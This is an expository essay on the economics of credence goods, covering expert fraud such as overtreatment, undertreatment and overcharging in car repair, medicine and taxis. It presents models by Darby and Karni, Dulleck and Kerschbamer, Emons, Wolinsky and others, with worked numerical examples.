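# Credence Goods: The Economics of Services Whose Quality Buyers Cannot Judge

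## Search, experience and credence goods

A credence good is a good or service whose buyer cannot easily tell, even after using it, whether it was the quality he needed. Car repairs and medical treatment are the standard examples, but a taxi ride across an unfamiliar city also qualifies. The seller is usually an expert who both diagnoses what the customer needs and supplies it, so he can profit from his own advice. Customers normally punish a bad seller by going elsewhere, but that works badly when they cannot tell a cheat from an honest seller. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term. Phillip Nelson had distinguished three years earlier between goods that buyers can inspect and goods that they have to try, and the paper added credence goods as a third class.

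A driver whose car grinds when he changes gear takes it to a garage, where the mechanic proposes a new gearbox. Before the repair, he can find out the garage's hourly rate, and afterward he can tell whether the grinding has stopped. But unless he pays somebody else to investigate, he never learns whether a small adjustment would have worked just as well. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with everyday advice for this situation, which is to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The old gearbox shows the driver that the mechanic changed it. But most drivers can't recognize a worn gearbox, so they still can't tell whether the change was necessary.

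### Inspecting and sampling

Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) dealt with what a buyer can learn before and after he pays. *Search And Experience Goods* (Leahy, 2005) restates the definitions. A search good has qualities that the consumer can determine before purchase, and an experience good has qualities that he cannot. Which class a good falls into depends partly on how hard or expensive it is to test before purchase. A shopper who wants a coat can try it on. Visiting each further shop takes time and travel, so he keeps looking until the improvement he expects from another visit no longer justifies them. Testing canned tuna before purchase would be far too expensive relative to the price of a can, so he buys a few brands and eats them. This information costs him the money he spends on brands he turns out not to like.

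Nelson concluded from this that sellers of experience goods should face customers who respond less to price, and should have more market power than sellers of search goods. A buyer has to purchase each brand to try it, so he tries only a few, settles on the best of them, and may never find out that a rival brand is slightly better. Nelson also expected buyers to rely more on recommendations for experience goods, because a friend's report on a brand of tuna can save them a purchase, whereas they can judge a coat by looking at it in the shop.

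Some of the evidence for the distinction comes from advertising. A shop that advertises a coat draws in people who then inspect its other coats, but shoppers cannot compare tuna this way. Nelson therefore expected shops' own advertisements to outnumber those of national brands by more for search goods than for experience goods, and a count in the *New York Times* over seven days in 1966–67 matched his prediction. In a 1974 follow-up he argued that makers of experience goods would advertise more heavily overall. Leahy checked this against newspaper figures for 1972. National-brand advertising averaged 0.43 percent of sales across eight categories of experience goods and 0.11 percent across five categories of search goods. The sample is small, and tobacco, at 1.6 percent, raises the experience-goods average considerably. The gap still held in a test on logarithms, which gives such outliers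 less weight.

Leahy's retail data put jewelry, watches and silverware in one category, but Nelson had counted watches as experience goods and the other two as search goods, so Leahy had to run the comparison both ways. Even a single good can fall into more than one class, since a buyer sees the color of a watch in the shop but finds out later whether it keeps time. The usual reply to this objection is that the classes apply to qualities, and that "experience good" is shorthand for a good whose most important qualities show up only in use. In car repair, the hourly rate is a search quality and how quietly the gearbox runs is an experience quality. Whether the car needs a new gearbox is a credence quality, unless the customer is a mechanic.

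This reply seems right, but it can make credence goods look like experience goods whose quality the buyer never discovers. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point to a difference in what the buyer wants. With an experience good such as wine, he always values higher quality more, and at given prices he can say which quality he prefers. With a credence good such as car repair, quality beyond what is sufficient adds nothing for him, and he cannot say which quality he prefers even when he knows all the prices, because he does not know what is wrong with his car. Recommendations are also much less useful for credence goods, because a friend can report that his car runs well after a repair but usually does not know whether it needed the work.

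### How far a garage takes fraud

The customer's ignorance would do little harm if he bought the diagnosis from one person and the repair from another, since an adviser who doesn't sell repairs has nothing to gain by exaggerating. Darby and Karni explained that customers usually buy both from the same person because it saves labor. To find out why a gearbox grinds, a mechanic may have to take it out and open it, and he can then fix it for little more. A customer who has the repair done elsewhere pays for much of the same labor twice. Buying both together avoids this expense but exposes him to fraud. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, attribute the 1973 result to the gap in expertise and this saving from joint provision.

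In economics, fraud has a broader meaning than in criminal law. Karni (2018), in a dictionary entry, defines it as misrepresenting one's information to persuade another person to make a choice he would not have made had he known the truth. A garage that does this gains on each unnecessary hour of work it sells, but risks losing the customer if he finds out. The more it exaggerates, the more likely he is to become suspicious and ask someone else. The garage therefore adds unnecessary hours until one more would cost it as much in expected lost business as it brings in.

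Darby and Karni made this case mainly in prose, but it fits into a line of algebra. Let $m$ be the garage's profit on an hour of work, $x$ the number of unnecessary hours, $q(x)$ the chance that the customer finds out, and $V$ the value of his future business. The garage then chooses $x$ to maximize

$$mx - q(x)V,$$

and it stops where $m = q'(x)V$. Suppose that an hour brings $40 in profit, that the customer's future business is worth $1,000, and that the chance of discovery is $x^2/100$. The garage adds two unnecessary hours. It gains $80 and runs a 4 percent risk of losing the customer, which costs it $40 on average. Honesty would bring in $40 less.

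The amount of idle time in the workshop changes $m$. When mechanics are idle, an unnecessary hour earns the garage nearly the whole hourly price, because it pays their wages anyway. When cars are waiting, an unnecessary hour on one car displaces an equally profitable necessary hour on the next, so the gain from overselling shrinks toward zero, and the longer wait may drive customers away. A full garage can still bill for hours it didn't work, since these take up no workshop time. Dulleck and Kerschbamer find both cases in the 1973 article: unnecessary work when capacity exceeds demand, and charges for work not done when demand exceeds capacity. They also note that the assumptions change, because the customer can implicitly check what work the garage did in the first case but not in the second. The difference between idle and busy garages is therefore partly due to what their customers can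 check.

Some evidence supports the effect of idle time. *Preventive-Service Fraud in Credence Good Markets* (Karni, 2022) cites a field experiment in which Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists. Dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to propose unnecessary treatment. This fits the argument, although a short wait may also mean that patients have learned to avoid that dentist.

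Reputation and long relationships discourage fraud by raising $V$. A garage with regular customers has much more future business to lose than a highway garage serving strangers, which has almost none, and it loses even more if an angry customer tells the neighbors. In the example above, doubling the value of the customer to $2,000 cuts the padding from two hours to one. Darby and Karni called a lasting tie between seller and customer a "client relationship". It also gives the customer more evidence, because one new gearbox proves nothing but a third in five years begins to look odd. But reputation only works if somebody discovers the fraud, and credence qualities are by definition ones that customers can seldom check.

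A more drastic remedy is to combine buyer and seller. A company that leases out cars and pays for their upkeep has no reason to make unnecessary repairs. Leahy summarizes the 1973 result this way: fraud persists because it is costly both to determine quality and to integrate buyer and seller. Leasing has its own problems, since a driver who does not own the car may treat it badly, and a garage paid a flat yearly fee gains by doing too little work.

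The "optimal amount of fraud" therefore means primarily the amount that is best for the seller, at which his marginal gain equals his marginal expected loss. Competition need not drive this amount to zero, because an honest garage cannot easily prove that its diagnosis is honest. Some fraud can also be optimal for society, because second opinions and inspectors cost money, and past some point another dollar spent on catching fraud prevents less than a dollar of waste. This does not justify the fraud that actually occurs, which could be well above this level.

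Darby and Karni's 1973 argument does little to model how customers behave. The chance that fraud is discovered depends on how many customers seek second opinions, which depends on how much fraud they expect, so a full account has to solve for both at once. Darby and Karni also took prices as given. Karni conceded the general point almost half a century later, writing with Chiu that the original work "lacks the formal structure" needed for subtler conclusions.

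In Chiu and Karni's game, two garages charge the same hourly price and can see each other's queues. Customers differ in their impatience and in what a second opinion costs them, and they learn the length of a queue only when they arrive. A customer may take the first diagnosis to the other garage and come back without losing his place. The game has no equilibrium without fraud, and the amount of fraud depends on the queues. If both garages were always honest, nobody would pay for a second opinion, and a garage with idle mechanics could then safely pad its diagnoses. The result depends on the fixed hourly price, under which a longer job always earns more. Dulleck and Kerschbamer reach a more hopeful conclusion when experts post a separate price for each treatment.

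In his 2022 paper, Karni turned to client relationships, using the example of dentists who recommend preventive work. A patient returns to his regular dentist if a second one agrees with the diagnosis, and changes dentists if the second one exposes it as false. The second dentist always tells the truth in this model, because confirming a false diagnosis earns him only the examination fee, while exposing it wins him a patient. Some fraud persists because a second opinion costs money, takes effort and may only confirm the first, so the more risk-averse patients accept what their own dentist proposes. Loyalty reduces fraud somewhat, because the dentist has more to lose.

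### Three ways to cheat

Most later work replaces hours of labor with a simpler choice between two treatments. The customer has either a minor or a major problem. The minor treatment is cheap and fixes only a minor problem, while the major treatment is expensive and fixes either.

| | Receives minor treatment | Receives major treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs minor treatment** | Problem solved; correct treatment | Problem solved; overtreatment |
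| **Needs major treatment** | Problem remains; undertreatment | Problem solved; correct treatment |

Overtreatment means supplying the major treatment when the minor one would have been enough, and undertreatment means supplying the minor treatment when the customer needed the major one. In three of the four combinations of need and treatment, the car works again and the customer is satisfied, even if he paid for a gearbox he did not need. He has reason to complain only after undertreatment, because the car still does not work.

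The third way to cheat is overcharging, which means supplying the minor treatment and billing for the major one. It is not in the table because it concerns the bill, and the treatment may be correct. A man who drives home in a working car with a bill for a new gearbox may have needed the gearbox and got it, got it without needing it, or been billed for it when the mechanic only tightened something. By looking under the hood, he might be able to see whether the gearbox is new, but he won't be able to tell whether he needed it.

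The three kinds of cheating also do different kinds of damage. Overtreatment wastes the extra cost of the major treatment, and undertreatment wastes whatever the expert spent on a repair that failed. Overcharging at first only moves money from the customer to the expert, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that it becomes wasteful in the long run if people put off repairs and medical checkups because of their last bill.

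The table simplifies by assuming that the right treatment always works and that nothing else goes wrong afterward. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, illustrates the overtreatment cell with brake shoes, which work just as well when a mechanic replaces them too early as when he replaces them on time. But he also notes that a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was sound at the last checkup, so a toothache does not prove that the dentist neglected anything. When chance affects the outcome, an undertreated patient may not be able to prove his case either.

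### Two uses of the term

Economists have since used "credence good" for two different things, and Dulleck and colleagues trace both back to the 1973 article. In the first, the customer does not know what he needs but can observe how well what he gets serves him, like a driver who knows only that his car runs. In the second, he knows what he wants but cannot check whether he got it. Organic food is the usual example, along with dolphin-safe tuna and electricity from low-emission plants. An organic carrot may taste the same as any other, so a shopper who pays extra for one cannot tell by eating it whether it is organic.

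The distinction affects which remedies work. An inspector can certify how carrots were grown, and the shopper can then learn all he wanted to know from an honest label. A label on a gearbox can certify that it is new and that the mechanic installed it, but the driver still does not know whether he needed one. Overtreatment has no real counterpart among organic carrots, where the main danger is paying for a quality that the seller did not supply. The theory of expert services, from Darby and Karni's example of car repair onward, concerns cases like the gearbox, in which the buyer does not know what he needs.

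## How posted prices can keep an expert honest

Darby and Karni took the price of an hour's work as given. Later economists let experts choose their own prices and reached results that seemed to contradict each other. In some models the experts were honest, in others they overcharged, and in others customers wasted money on repeated diagnoses. Dulleck and Kerschbamer traced most of these differences to four conditions that earlier authors had assumed or dropped, often without saying so. Their 2006 model came after the ones it explains, but it is the easiest place to start because it supplies the terms for comparing them.

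### The game and its four conditions

The game begins when each garage posts a price for the minor treatment and a price for the major one. A driver whose car has broken down sees these prices and decides which garage to visit, if any. The garage diagnoses the car, always correctly, and performs one of the two treatments. Then it presents a bill, which may not match the work. The driver knows how likely a major problem is and what each treatment costs the garage, but he cannot check the diagnosis before the garage does the work.

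Suppose the minor treatment costs the garage 20 and the major one 60, and half of all breakdowns are major. A working car is worth 110 to the driver, and a broken one is worth nothing. Each diagnosis costs him 30, which covers his time and a fair fee to the garage. Since an honest garage spends an average of 40 per repair, a visit creates a gain of 110 − 30 − 40 = 40, which the driver and the garage can divide between them.

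Homogeneity means that all drivers have the same chance of a major problem and value a working car equally. Commitment ties the driver to the garage once it has diagnosed his car. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) point out in *Credence goods in the literature* that commitment also binds the garage, which has to treat the car at the posted price even if it loses money. Under liability, the garage cannot supply the minor treatment to a car that needs the major one. Under verifiability, it cannot bill for a treatment it did not supply.

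Dulleck and Kerschbamer's main result is that, given homogeneity and commitment, every driver gets the treatment he needs if either liability or verifiability holds. No inspector or court has to check the diagnosis. The prices that produce this outcome depend on which of the two conditions holds.

### Equal markups

Under verifiability without liability, the driver can check that his gearbox is new, so the garage cannot overcharge him. It can still install a gearbox he does not need, or tighten a bolt when he needs a gearbox. Its choice depends only on the markups. If it charges 30 for the minor treatment and 80 for the major one, its markups are 10 and 20, and every car gets a new gearbox. At prices of 40 and 70, the markups are 20 and 10, and every car gets the minor treatment. The markups must be equal for the garage to gain nothing from a false diagnosis.

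A driver can work this out from the price list before he visits, and he will not pay for honest advice if the prices reward bad advice. Honesty is therefore profitable even for a monopolist, who can charge drivers everything the visit is worth to them.

| Markups | What drivers get | Most a driver will pay on average | Average cost | Profit per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | The treatment they need | 80 | 40 | 40 |
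| Higher on the major treatment | Always the major treatment | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Higher on the minor treatment | Always the minor treatment | 25 | 20 | 5 |

In the first two rows the driver is sure to end up with a working car, which is worth 110 to him. The diagnosis costs him 30, so he will pay 80. In the last row the car ends up working only half the time, so the repair is worth 55 to him on average, and he will pay 25 after subtracting the same 30.

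The ranking does not depend on these particular numbers. Let $v$ be the value of a cure, $k$ the cost of diagnosis, $h$ the chance of a major problem, and $c$ and $C$ the costs of the minor and major treatments. The monopolist's three profits are

$$v-k-c-h(C-c), \qquad v-k-C, \qquad (1-h)v-k-c.$$

The first exceeds the second by $(1-h)(C-c)$, the money wasted on unnecessary major treatments. It exceeds the third by $h(v-(C-c))$, the value of the missed cures minus what the garage saved by not attempting them. Both differences are positive if a cure is worth more than the extra cost of the major treatment. The monopolist bears the whole loss, because drivers lower what they are willing to pay by exactly the harm they expect. In the example he posts 60 and 100, which gives him 40 on either treatment and leaves the drivers with no gain.

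Competition leads to equal markups too. Suppose a garage attracts drivers with prices of 25 and 70. It replaces every gearbox and earns 10 per car. If it switched to 50 and 90, its drivers would still pay 70 on average for a repair that is sure to work, but it would earn 30. Unequal markups therefore cannot last. Garages with equal markups then undercut each other until prices fall to 20 and 60, and drivers keep the whole gain of 40. Two garages are enough, because each can serve any number of cars.

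Equal markups remove the garage's reason to cheat without giving it a reason to be honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an expert who earns the same either way does the right thing, and that everybody knows this. Slight guilt about giving the wrong treatment would have the same effect. Without such an assumption, the model has further equilibria in which drivers avoid garages with equal markups because they expect them to cheat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer dismiss these as implausible, which seems fair, but their result still depends on what experts do when they earn the same either way. Partial liability makes the result less fragile. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient Liability in Expert Markets*, found that under a range of liabilities an expert recommends the right treatment as long as the markups are close enough.

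A more serious weakness is that the argument depends on drivers seeing markups, but they see only prices. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call it "a very strong assumption" that customers know the experts' costs, and adopt it because every earlier model with verifiability had done so. In *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, Li, Ouyang and Zhang study an expert whose cost of repairing a major problem may be high or low. Even with both liability and verifiability, the expert sometimes uses the major treatment on minor problems.

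The monopolist's prices also depend on whether the driver is committed to accepting the repair. If diagnosis were free, he would want to charge 90 and 130, but a driver who was free to refuse would not pay 130 for a cure worth 110. *On the role of verifiability and commitment in credence goods markets* (Fong, Liu and Wright, 2014) shows that when customers are free to refuse, there are always equilibria with false recommendations.

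### One price for every repair

Under liability without verifiability, the driver cannot tell what the garage did to his car, but the garage has to make it work. Overtreatment would be pointless, since the garage can bill for a new gearbox without installing one. The remaining danger is overcharging. If the two posted prices differ, the garage will always bill the higher one, so drivers ignore the lower one and each garage in effect has a single price.

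Competition pushes this price down to 40, the average cost of an honest repair, while a monopolist charges 80. The garage keeps whatever it saves on a repair, so it does the cheapest work that fixes the car. At a price of 40, it earns 20 on each minor problem and loses 20 on each major one, so drivers with minor problems subsidize those with major ones. This arrangement fails if a second diagnosis is cheap and drivers with minor problems can leave for a garage that charges them less. The garage must also be required to repair the cars it loses money on. If it could turn them away after the diagnosis, the competitive price would be 60.

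A fixed price works like insurance. Because neglect does not make a repair more expensive, the owner has less reason to do maintenance, such as changing a car's oil. Curtis Taylor (1995) modeled this problem for a good that lasts longer when it is maintained. Taylor proposed that experts set the price after seeing how well the owner had maintained the good, or sign contracts covering several periods. Dulleck and Kerschbamer add that with verifiable treatment, equal markups would solve the problem, because the owner would pay more for a major repair. They also use the fixed price to explain American health maintenance organizations, which treat their members for a constant fee. The comparison holds only if something stops these organizations from undertreating their members, and patients often complain of undertreatment.

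When liability and verifiability both hold, the garage can cheat only by overtreating, and it has no reason to overtreat as long as the markup on the major treatment is no higher than the markup on the minor one. Many price lists meet this condition. Competing garages could charge 20 and 60, 30 and 50, or 40 for everything, since all of these average 40.

Taxis come close to this case. The passenger pays on arrival and the meter records the distance, so he mainly has to worry about detours. A fixed starting fee makes several short trips more profitable than one long one, so the driver has a reason to finish quickly. At quiet times this isn't enough, because no other passenger is waiting and anything the meter adds is nearly pure profit. At those times, only a flat fare removes the temptation to take a detour. A flat fare for every trip in a city would be impractical, but many cities have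 one for trips to the airport.

These results are for models with two kinds of problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer report that many of them still hold with more than two, but they may not hold in every richer model. In *Equilibrium information in credence goods* (Liu and Ma, 2024), the customer's loss can take any value in a continuous range, only the expert observes it, and every equilibrium leaves some losses unrepaired. The outcome becomes efficient if the expert can choose a diagnosis with only two possible results.

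### When neither condition holds

Without liability or verifiability, the garage gives every car the minor treatment and bills the higher of its two prices. Changing the price list cannot prevent this, because the minor treatment always costs the garage less and the bill is the same whichever treatment it provides. Drivers expect the repair to work half the time, which in the example is worth 55 to them, or 25 after the cost of diagnosis. The minor treatment costs the garage 20, so trade continues, at a price of 20 under competition and 25 under monopoly. Half the cars leave the garage still broken, and the gain from an average visit falls from 40 to 5.

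If a working car is worth 95 instead of 110, trade stops altogether. A repair that works half the time is then worth 47.50, which leaves 17.50 after the diagnosis, and no garage can supply even the minor treatment for that. Yet honest repair would still create a gain of 95 − 30 − 40 = 25 per driver. The general condition for trade is

$$v \geq \frac{c+k}{1-h},$$

which comes to 100 in the example. A higher chance of a major problem raises this threshold, so the market is most likely to fail where customers most often need the major treatment.

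Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare this breakdown to George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot recognize a good car will not pay enough for one. Their case assumes that drivers can at least tell whether the garage did anything. If they cannot, the garage does nothing, and the market disappears however much a working car is worth. A garage that depends on repeat business or its reputation might still behave better, but their model covers only a single visit.

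### Customers who differ

Customers are never exactly homogeneous, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede. Their differences do little harm when experts compete and treatment is verifiable, because prices of 20 and 60 give every driver honest service at cost. The differences cause problems when an expert has market power and can offer several price lists, but cannot tell which type of customer each driver is.

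Suppose that treatment is verifiable, there is only one garage, and drivers' chances of a major problem are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Each driver knows his own risk. If the garage can post only one price list, it charges 50 and 90 and treats everyone honestly. Drivers with a risk above 75 percent stay away, although repairing their cars would be worth the cost. This loss comes from ordinary monopoly pricing, not fraud.

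The garage can earn more by posting two price lists. The first offers honest treatment at 60 and 100, and the second offers the major treatment to everybody at 80. Drivers with a risk below one half choose the first list because they will probably pay only 60, and the others choose the second. The garage's profit per driver rises from 22.50 to 30 and no one stays away, but a quarter of the drivers on the second list get a major treatment they did not need. The garage cannot avoid this by offering high-risk drivers honest treatment at a lower price, because the low-risk drivers would take that offer too.

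The second list's effect on customers as a whole is a separate question from its effect on total gains. *Too Much or Too Little?* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov, 2014) found that a second list can raise or lower total gains. In the example they rise slightly, from 33.75 to 35 per driver, because the high-risk drivers now get their cars fixed. If a working car were worth 130, a garage with one list would serve every driver honestly, and adding the second list would cut the total from 60 to 55.

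The kind of mistreatment depends on how customers differ. If they face the same risk but value a working car differently, the garage may offer a cheap minor treatment without honest advice. Drivers who care less about the car take the chance that it won't fix the problem, while those who care more pay for a proper diagnosis. A liability rule would prevent this undertreatment, but it could leave some of the drivers who care less with no repair.

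Dulleck and colleagues see this pattern in the computer industry. In the 1980s, IBM sold low-powered machines through discount warehouses and gave advice only to customers who bought from its own sales staff. Dell later advised large clients on how much capacity they needed, while business customers who bought from its website usually got more than they needed. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that customers at first differed mainly in how much they valued a suitable computer, and later in how much capacity they were likely to need. This fits their model, but cheaper computing power could also explain why discount machines became more powerful.

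### Experts with a fixed number of hours

In the 2006 model, a garage can serve any number of cars, so it never has idle mechanics or a queue. Winand Emons's *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) allows for both. Its experts provide verifiable services without liability. Each expert who enters the market commits a fixed number of hours that he cannot use for anything else, so an extra repair costs him nothing until those hours run out.

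Let $D$ and $R$ be the prices of a diagnosis and a repair, and $d$ and $r$ the hours they take. An expert with more customers than he can serve compares what each activity earns per hour. He is honest only if they earn the same, which means that

$$R = \frac{rD}{d}.$$

If a one-hour diagnosis costs 60, a three-hour repair should cost 180, so that the garage earns 60 an hour from either. If the repair costs 240, the garage earns 80 an hour from repairs, so it repairs every car it diagnoses, including those that don't need it. If the repair costs 120, the garage earns only 40 an hour from repairs, so it skips necessary ones to get to the next diagnosis.

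Darby and Karni had already argued that mechanics with idle time are more likely to sell unnecessary repairs. Emons added that the temptation also depends on prices, which experts can change. When an expert has spare time, he profits from an unnecessary repair at any positive price, so he is honest only if repairs are free.

The prices that experts choose depend on how many of them have entered. Suppose that four garages could serve the whole market honestly, that half of the cars need a repair, and that honest service is worth 150 to an average driver. If no more than four garages are active, all of them are busy and can charge the full 150. An average car takes an hour of diagnosis and an hour and a half of repair, so they charge 60 an hour. With a fifth garage, mechanics have more hours available than customers need, and competition drives the prices of both diagnosis and repair to zero.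 The garages are honest in either case. The prediction of free repairs is clearly extreme, and it follows from treating the mechanics' time as already paid for and ignoring the cost of parts.

The market can end up with too many or too few garages because each must decide whether to enter without knowing how many others will. Four would be ideal, but in the equilibrium where all five follow the same strategy, each enters at random with a probability that makes its expected profit zero. If the owners could earn 30 an hour elsewhere, this probability is about 84 percent. All five enter 42 percent of the time and lose their investment. Exactly four enter 40 percent of the time. The rest of the time, fewer than four enter and some drivers find no garage with time for them. The model also has equilibria in which four garages enter and the fifth stays out. These are efficient, although the garages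 keep the entire gain, and Emons suggests that a regulator could bring one about through licensing.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer regard the entry problem as a coordination failure unrelated to credence goods, and the rest of the model as a case of equal markups. In a busy garage, the true cost of a repair includes the other work it displaces, so equal markups mean equal profit per hour. In an idle garage, an hour displaces nothing, so the markups are equal only if the two prices are equal. Many garages set standard times for each job and charge one hourly rate, as the rule prescribes for busy garages, although a single rate may also just be easier to calculate.

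Emons needed some convenient assumptions to get honest service in every case. He treated customers as a continuous mass, because with a finite number of them a garage would sometimes find more healthy cars than it expected and fill the spare hours with unnecessary repairs. He also assumed that a whole number of garages exactly covers demand. If demand filled seven and a half garages, the eighth would have some idle hours, but too few for the others to serve all the customers of a garage that raised its prices, so zero prices would no longer be stable.

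Dulleck and Kerschbamer raise a more practical difficulty with their own result, which concerns idle garages. Suppose that a car needs either a new fuse or a new engine. For an idle garage to have no reason to prefer one repair, it would have to earn as much on the fuse as on the engine. If it makes 300 on an engine, a fuse that costs 5 would have to sell for 305. Few customers would accept this, and many would warn their friends. Without such prices, customers are right to fear paying for an unnecessary engine, even when they can see the new engine and can refuse to pay if the car doesn't run. In *Searching for Treatment*, Obradovits and Plaickner (2023) likewise note that overtreatment is common but hard to explain when experts are free to set their prices. They explain it through costly search and outside firms that sell minor treatments without knowing whether they will work. A busy garage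 can charge much more for an engine than for a fuse and still be honest, because the engine takes many more hours. Dulleck and Kerschbamer therefore recommend choosing an expert with a long queue.

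## Second opinions and the effort put into diagnosis

Most of the results so far assume that the driver has his car repaired by the garage that diagnosed it. That is realistic when the mechanic has to open the gearbox to look at it. But many diagnoses are cheap, and then the driver can hear the diagnosis and leave without buying the repair. This freedom can expose a dishonest garage, but it can also undo the prices that kept garages honest.

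### A rival who does only minor repairs

Suppose again that garages must make the car work but drivers cannot tell which repair they got. A minor repair still costs the garage 20 and a major one 60, and half of all problems are major, so competing garages charge 40 for either. A diagnosis now costs the driver 10 instead of 30, so he expects to spend 50 in total.

A rival can take the minor repairs, the profitable half of this business, by offering them for 30 and posting a price of 100 for major ones, which nobody will pay. A driver who goes there first spends 10 on the diagnosis. Half the time he then pays 30 for a minor repair. Otherwise he goes to an ordinary garage, where he pays 10 for another diagnosis and 40 for the repair. His average cost is 10 + 15 + 25 = 50, the same as before, so the rival attracts every driver if it charges anything less than 30 for minor repairs. It earns up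 to 10 on each one. The ordinary garages are left with the major problems, lose 20 on each, and cannot keep their price at 40.

Drivers can trust the rival because its price for major repairs is absurdly high. If it exaggerated a minor problem, the driver would leave and it would earn nothing. If it promised a minor repair for a car that needed a major one, it would have to do the major repair at the minor-repair price of 30.

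In the earlier notation, with $k$ as the cost of a diagnosis, the most the rival can charge is

$$c+h(C-c)-\frac{hk}{1-h}.$$

The first two terms are the ordinary garages' price, and the last compensates the driver for the risk of paying for two diagnoses. The rival makes a profit if the whole expression exceeds $c$, which means that

$$k<(1-h)(C-c).$$

The threshold is 20 in the example. When a diagnosis cost 30, the rival would have had to charge 10 for a repair that cost it 20, so it could not profitably undercut the single price. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that the threshold rises to $(1-h)(C-c)/h$, or 40 in the example, if garages may turn drivers away after the diagnosis.

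In *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, Wolinsky (1993) showed that garages in such a market can end up specializing. Some do minor repairs for 20 and charge too much for major ones to attract that work, while others charge 60 for any repair. With at least two garages of each type, competition keeps both prices at cost. Every driver starts at a cheap garage, and those with major problems then go to an expensive one. Nobody cheats, but the average driver now spends 10 + 10 + 35 = 55 instead of 50. The extra 5 pays for a second diagnosis, which half the drivers need only because the first garage won't do major repairs.

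No single garage can end this waste by going back to one price. If it charged 42 for every repair, drivers would still do better to try a cheap garage first. They would come to this one only with major problems, and it would lose 18 on each. The waste disappears if drivers can verify the repair. Each garage can then charge 20 for a minor repair and 60 for a major one, so a specialist has no overpriced minor repairs to undercut.

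Wolinsky's example was car repair, where backyard garages do minor jobs and certified dealers do all repairs. Some drivers, presumably those with more time, try the backyard garage first. This matches the prediction, although a backyard garage may also turn down major jobs because it lacks the equipment.

Wolinsky expected customers to rely on search where searching and diagnosis are cheap, and on reputation where they are expensive. The 1991 working paper of the same title adds that accurate diagnoses also favor search. Where customers search, they compare binding estimates from experts. Where they rely on reputation, experts bill after the work, and the fear of a bad name restrains them. Estimates seem suited to a dented door, and reputation to a noise somewhere in the gearbox. When experts make mistakes, each customer who shops around also imposes a cost on others, and prices tend to rise.

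Search and reputation can also work together. Fong, Liu and Meng (2018), in *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets*, studied customers who deal with experts repeatedly. If there is only one expert, customers can monitor his honesty only by sometimes refusing his services. If experts compete, customers can monitor them more efficiently by getting a second opinion.

### Garages that sometimes overcharge

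Garages in Wolinsky's specialized market are honest because they can choose prices that make lying pointless. In *Honesty in a Model of Strategic Information Transmission* (1987), Carolyn Pitchik and Andrew Schotter had taken prices as given and found that experts sometimes lie and customers sometimes walk away.

Suppose that every garage charges 36 for a minor repair and 60 for a major one, and that a diagnosis costs only 4. A garage that tells the truth about a minor problem earns 16 for certain. If it does the minor repair and bills for a major one it earns 40, but only if the driver agrees. Consider the following behavior:

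- Garages exaggerate a third of all minor problems.
- A driver who hears at his first garage that he needs a major repair accepts a quarter of the time. Otherwise he goes to a second garage and accepts whatever it recommends.

Neither side can gain by changing its behavior. When a garage tells a driver that his problem is major, there is a one-in-four chance that it is minor. If it is minor, a second garage would say so two times in three, so a second opinion has a one-in-six chance of saving him 24. The average saving is therefore 4, which is what the second opinion costs. A garage cannot tell whether a driver is on his first or second visit. Across both kinds of visit, an exaggerated diagnosis succeeds 40 percent of the time and earns the garage an average of 16, the same as an honest one.

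A sixth of drivers with minor problems end up overcharged. The overcharge only transfers money, but half of all drivers also pay 4 for a second diagnosis. Three quarters of those drivers do have a major problem, so the second diagnosis only confirms the first.

The same prices also allow an equilibrium with more cheating, in which garages exaggerate half of all minor problems. A second opinion is worth little when nearly every garage is honest, because the first diagnosis was probably right, or when nearly every garage cheats, because the second garage probably will too. Drivers therefore pay for a second diagnosis only if it is quite cheap. At a price of 10, no driver in the example would get one.

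The arrangement collapses if garages can set their own prices. A garage could keep its minor repair at 36 and raise its major one to 70. Drivers would know that it had no reason to exaggerate, since anyone told to pay 70 could get the repair elsewhere for 60 plus another diagnosis. The average driver who started there would spend 54 instead of 56, so the garage would attract every driver. Dulleck and Kerschbamer therefore obtain the overcharging equilibrium only by imposing a rule that keeps the major price within a narrow range, here between 60 and 64. They call such a rule unrealistic. Wolinsky thought that overcharging might survive flexible prices if there were few enough experts, but in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's version it does not. But fixed fees are common in medicine, so the rule is less artificial there than in car repair.

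### Getting the mechanic to look

In all these models the expert learns what is wrong without effort. A real mechanic has to spend time on the diagnosis, and the driver cannot see how hard he tried. Baumann and Rasch (2023), in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, point out that a wrong recommendation may come from an inaccurate diagnosis rather than fraud. Equal markups do not discourage carelessness, because a mechanic who earns 20 on any repair earns it even if he skips the diagnosis, and a diagnosis takes time.

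*Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) studies diagnostic effort separately from lying. All services in the model cost the same to provide, so an expert who knows what the customer needs has no reason to misreport it. An expert who makes an effort always identifies the right service. The customer cannot observe the effort, and nobody can prove whether the service worked, but the customer can collect opinions and prices from several experts.

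A simplified example shows how comparing opinions can reward effort. Suppose a car may have any of a great many faults, so that a guess is practically never right, and that a proper look costs the mechanic 5. If drivers always accept the first opinion, he earns his markup either way and doesn't look. Now let some drivers visit a second garage and buy only if the two diagnoses agree. Mechanics who have both looked will agree, whereas a guess will match nothing. Assume that the second garage does look, and that the driver picks at random between two garages that agree. Looking then raises the first mechanic's chance of a sale to such a driver from zero to one half. If $y$ is the share of drivers who check and $m$ is the markup, looking pays when

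$$\frac{ym}{2}\geq 5.$$

At a markup of 40, the mechanic will look if at least a quarter of drivers check. The share needed rises to half at a markup of 20 and to all drivers at 10. Below 10, the mechanic won't look no matter how many drivers check.

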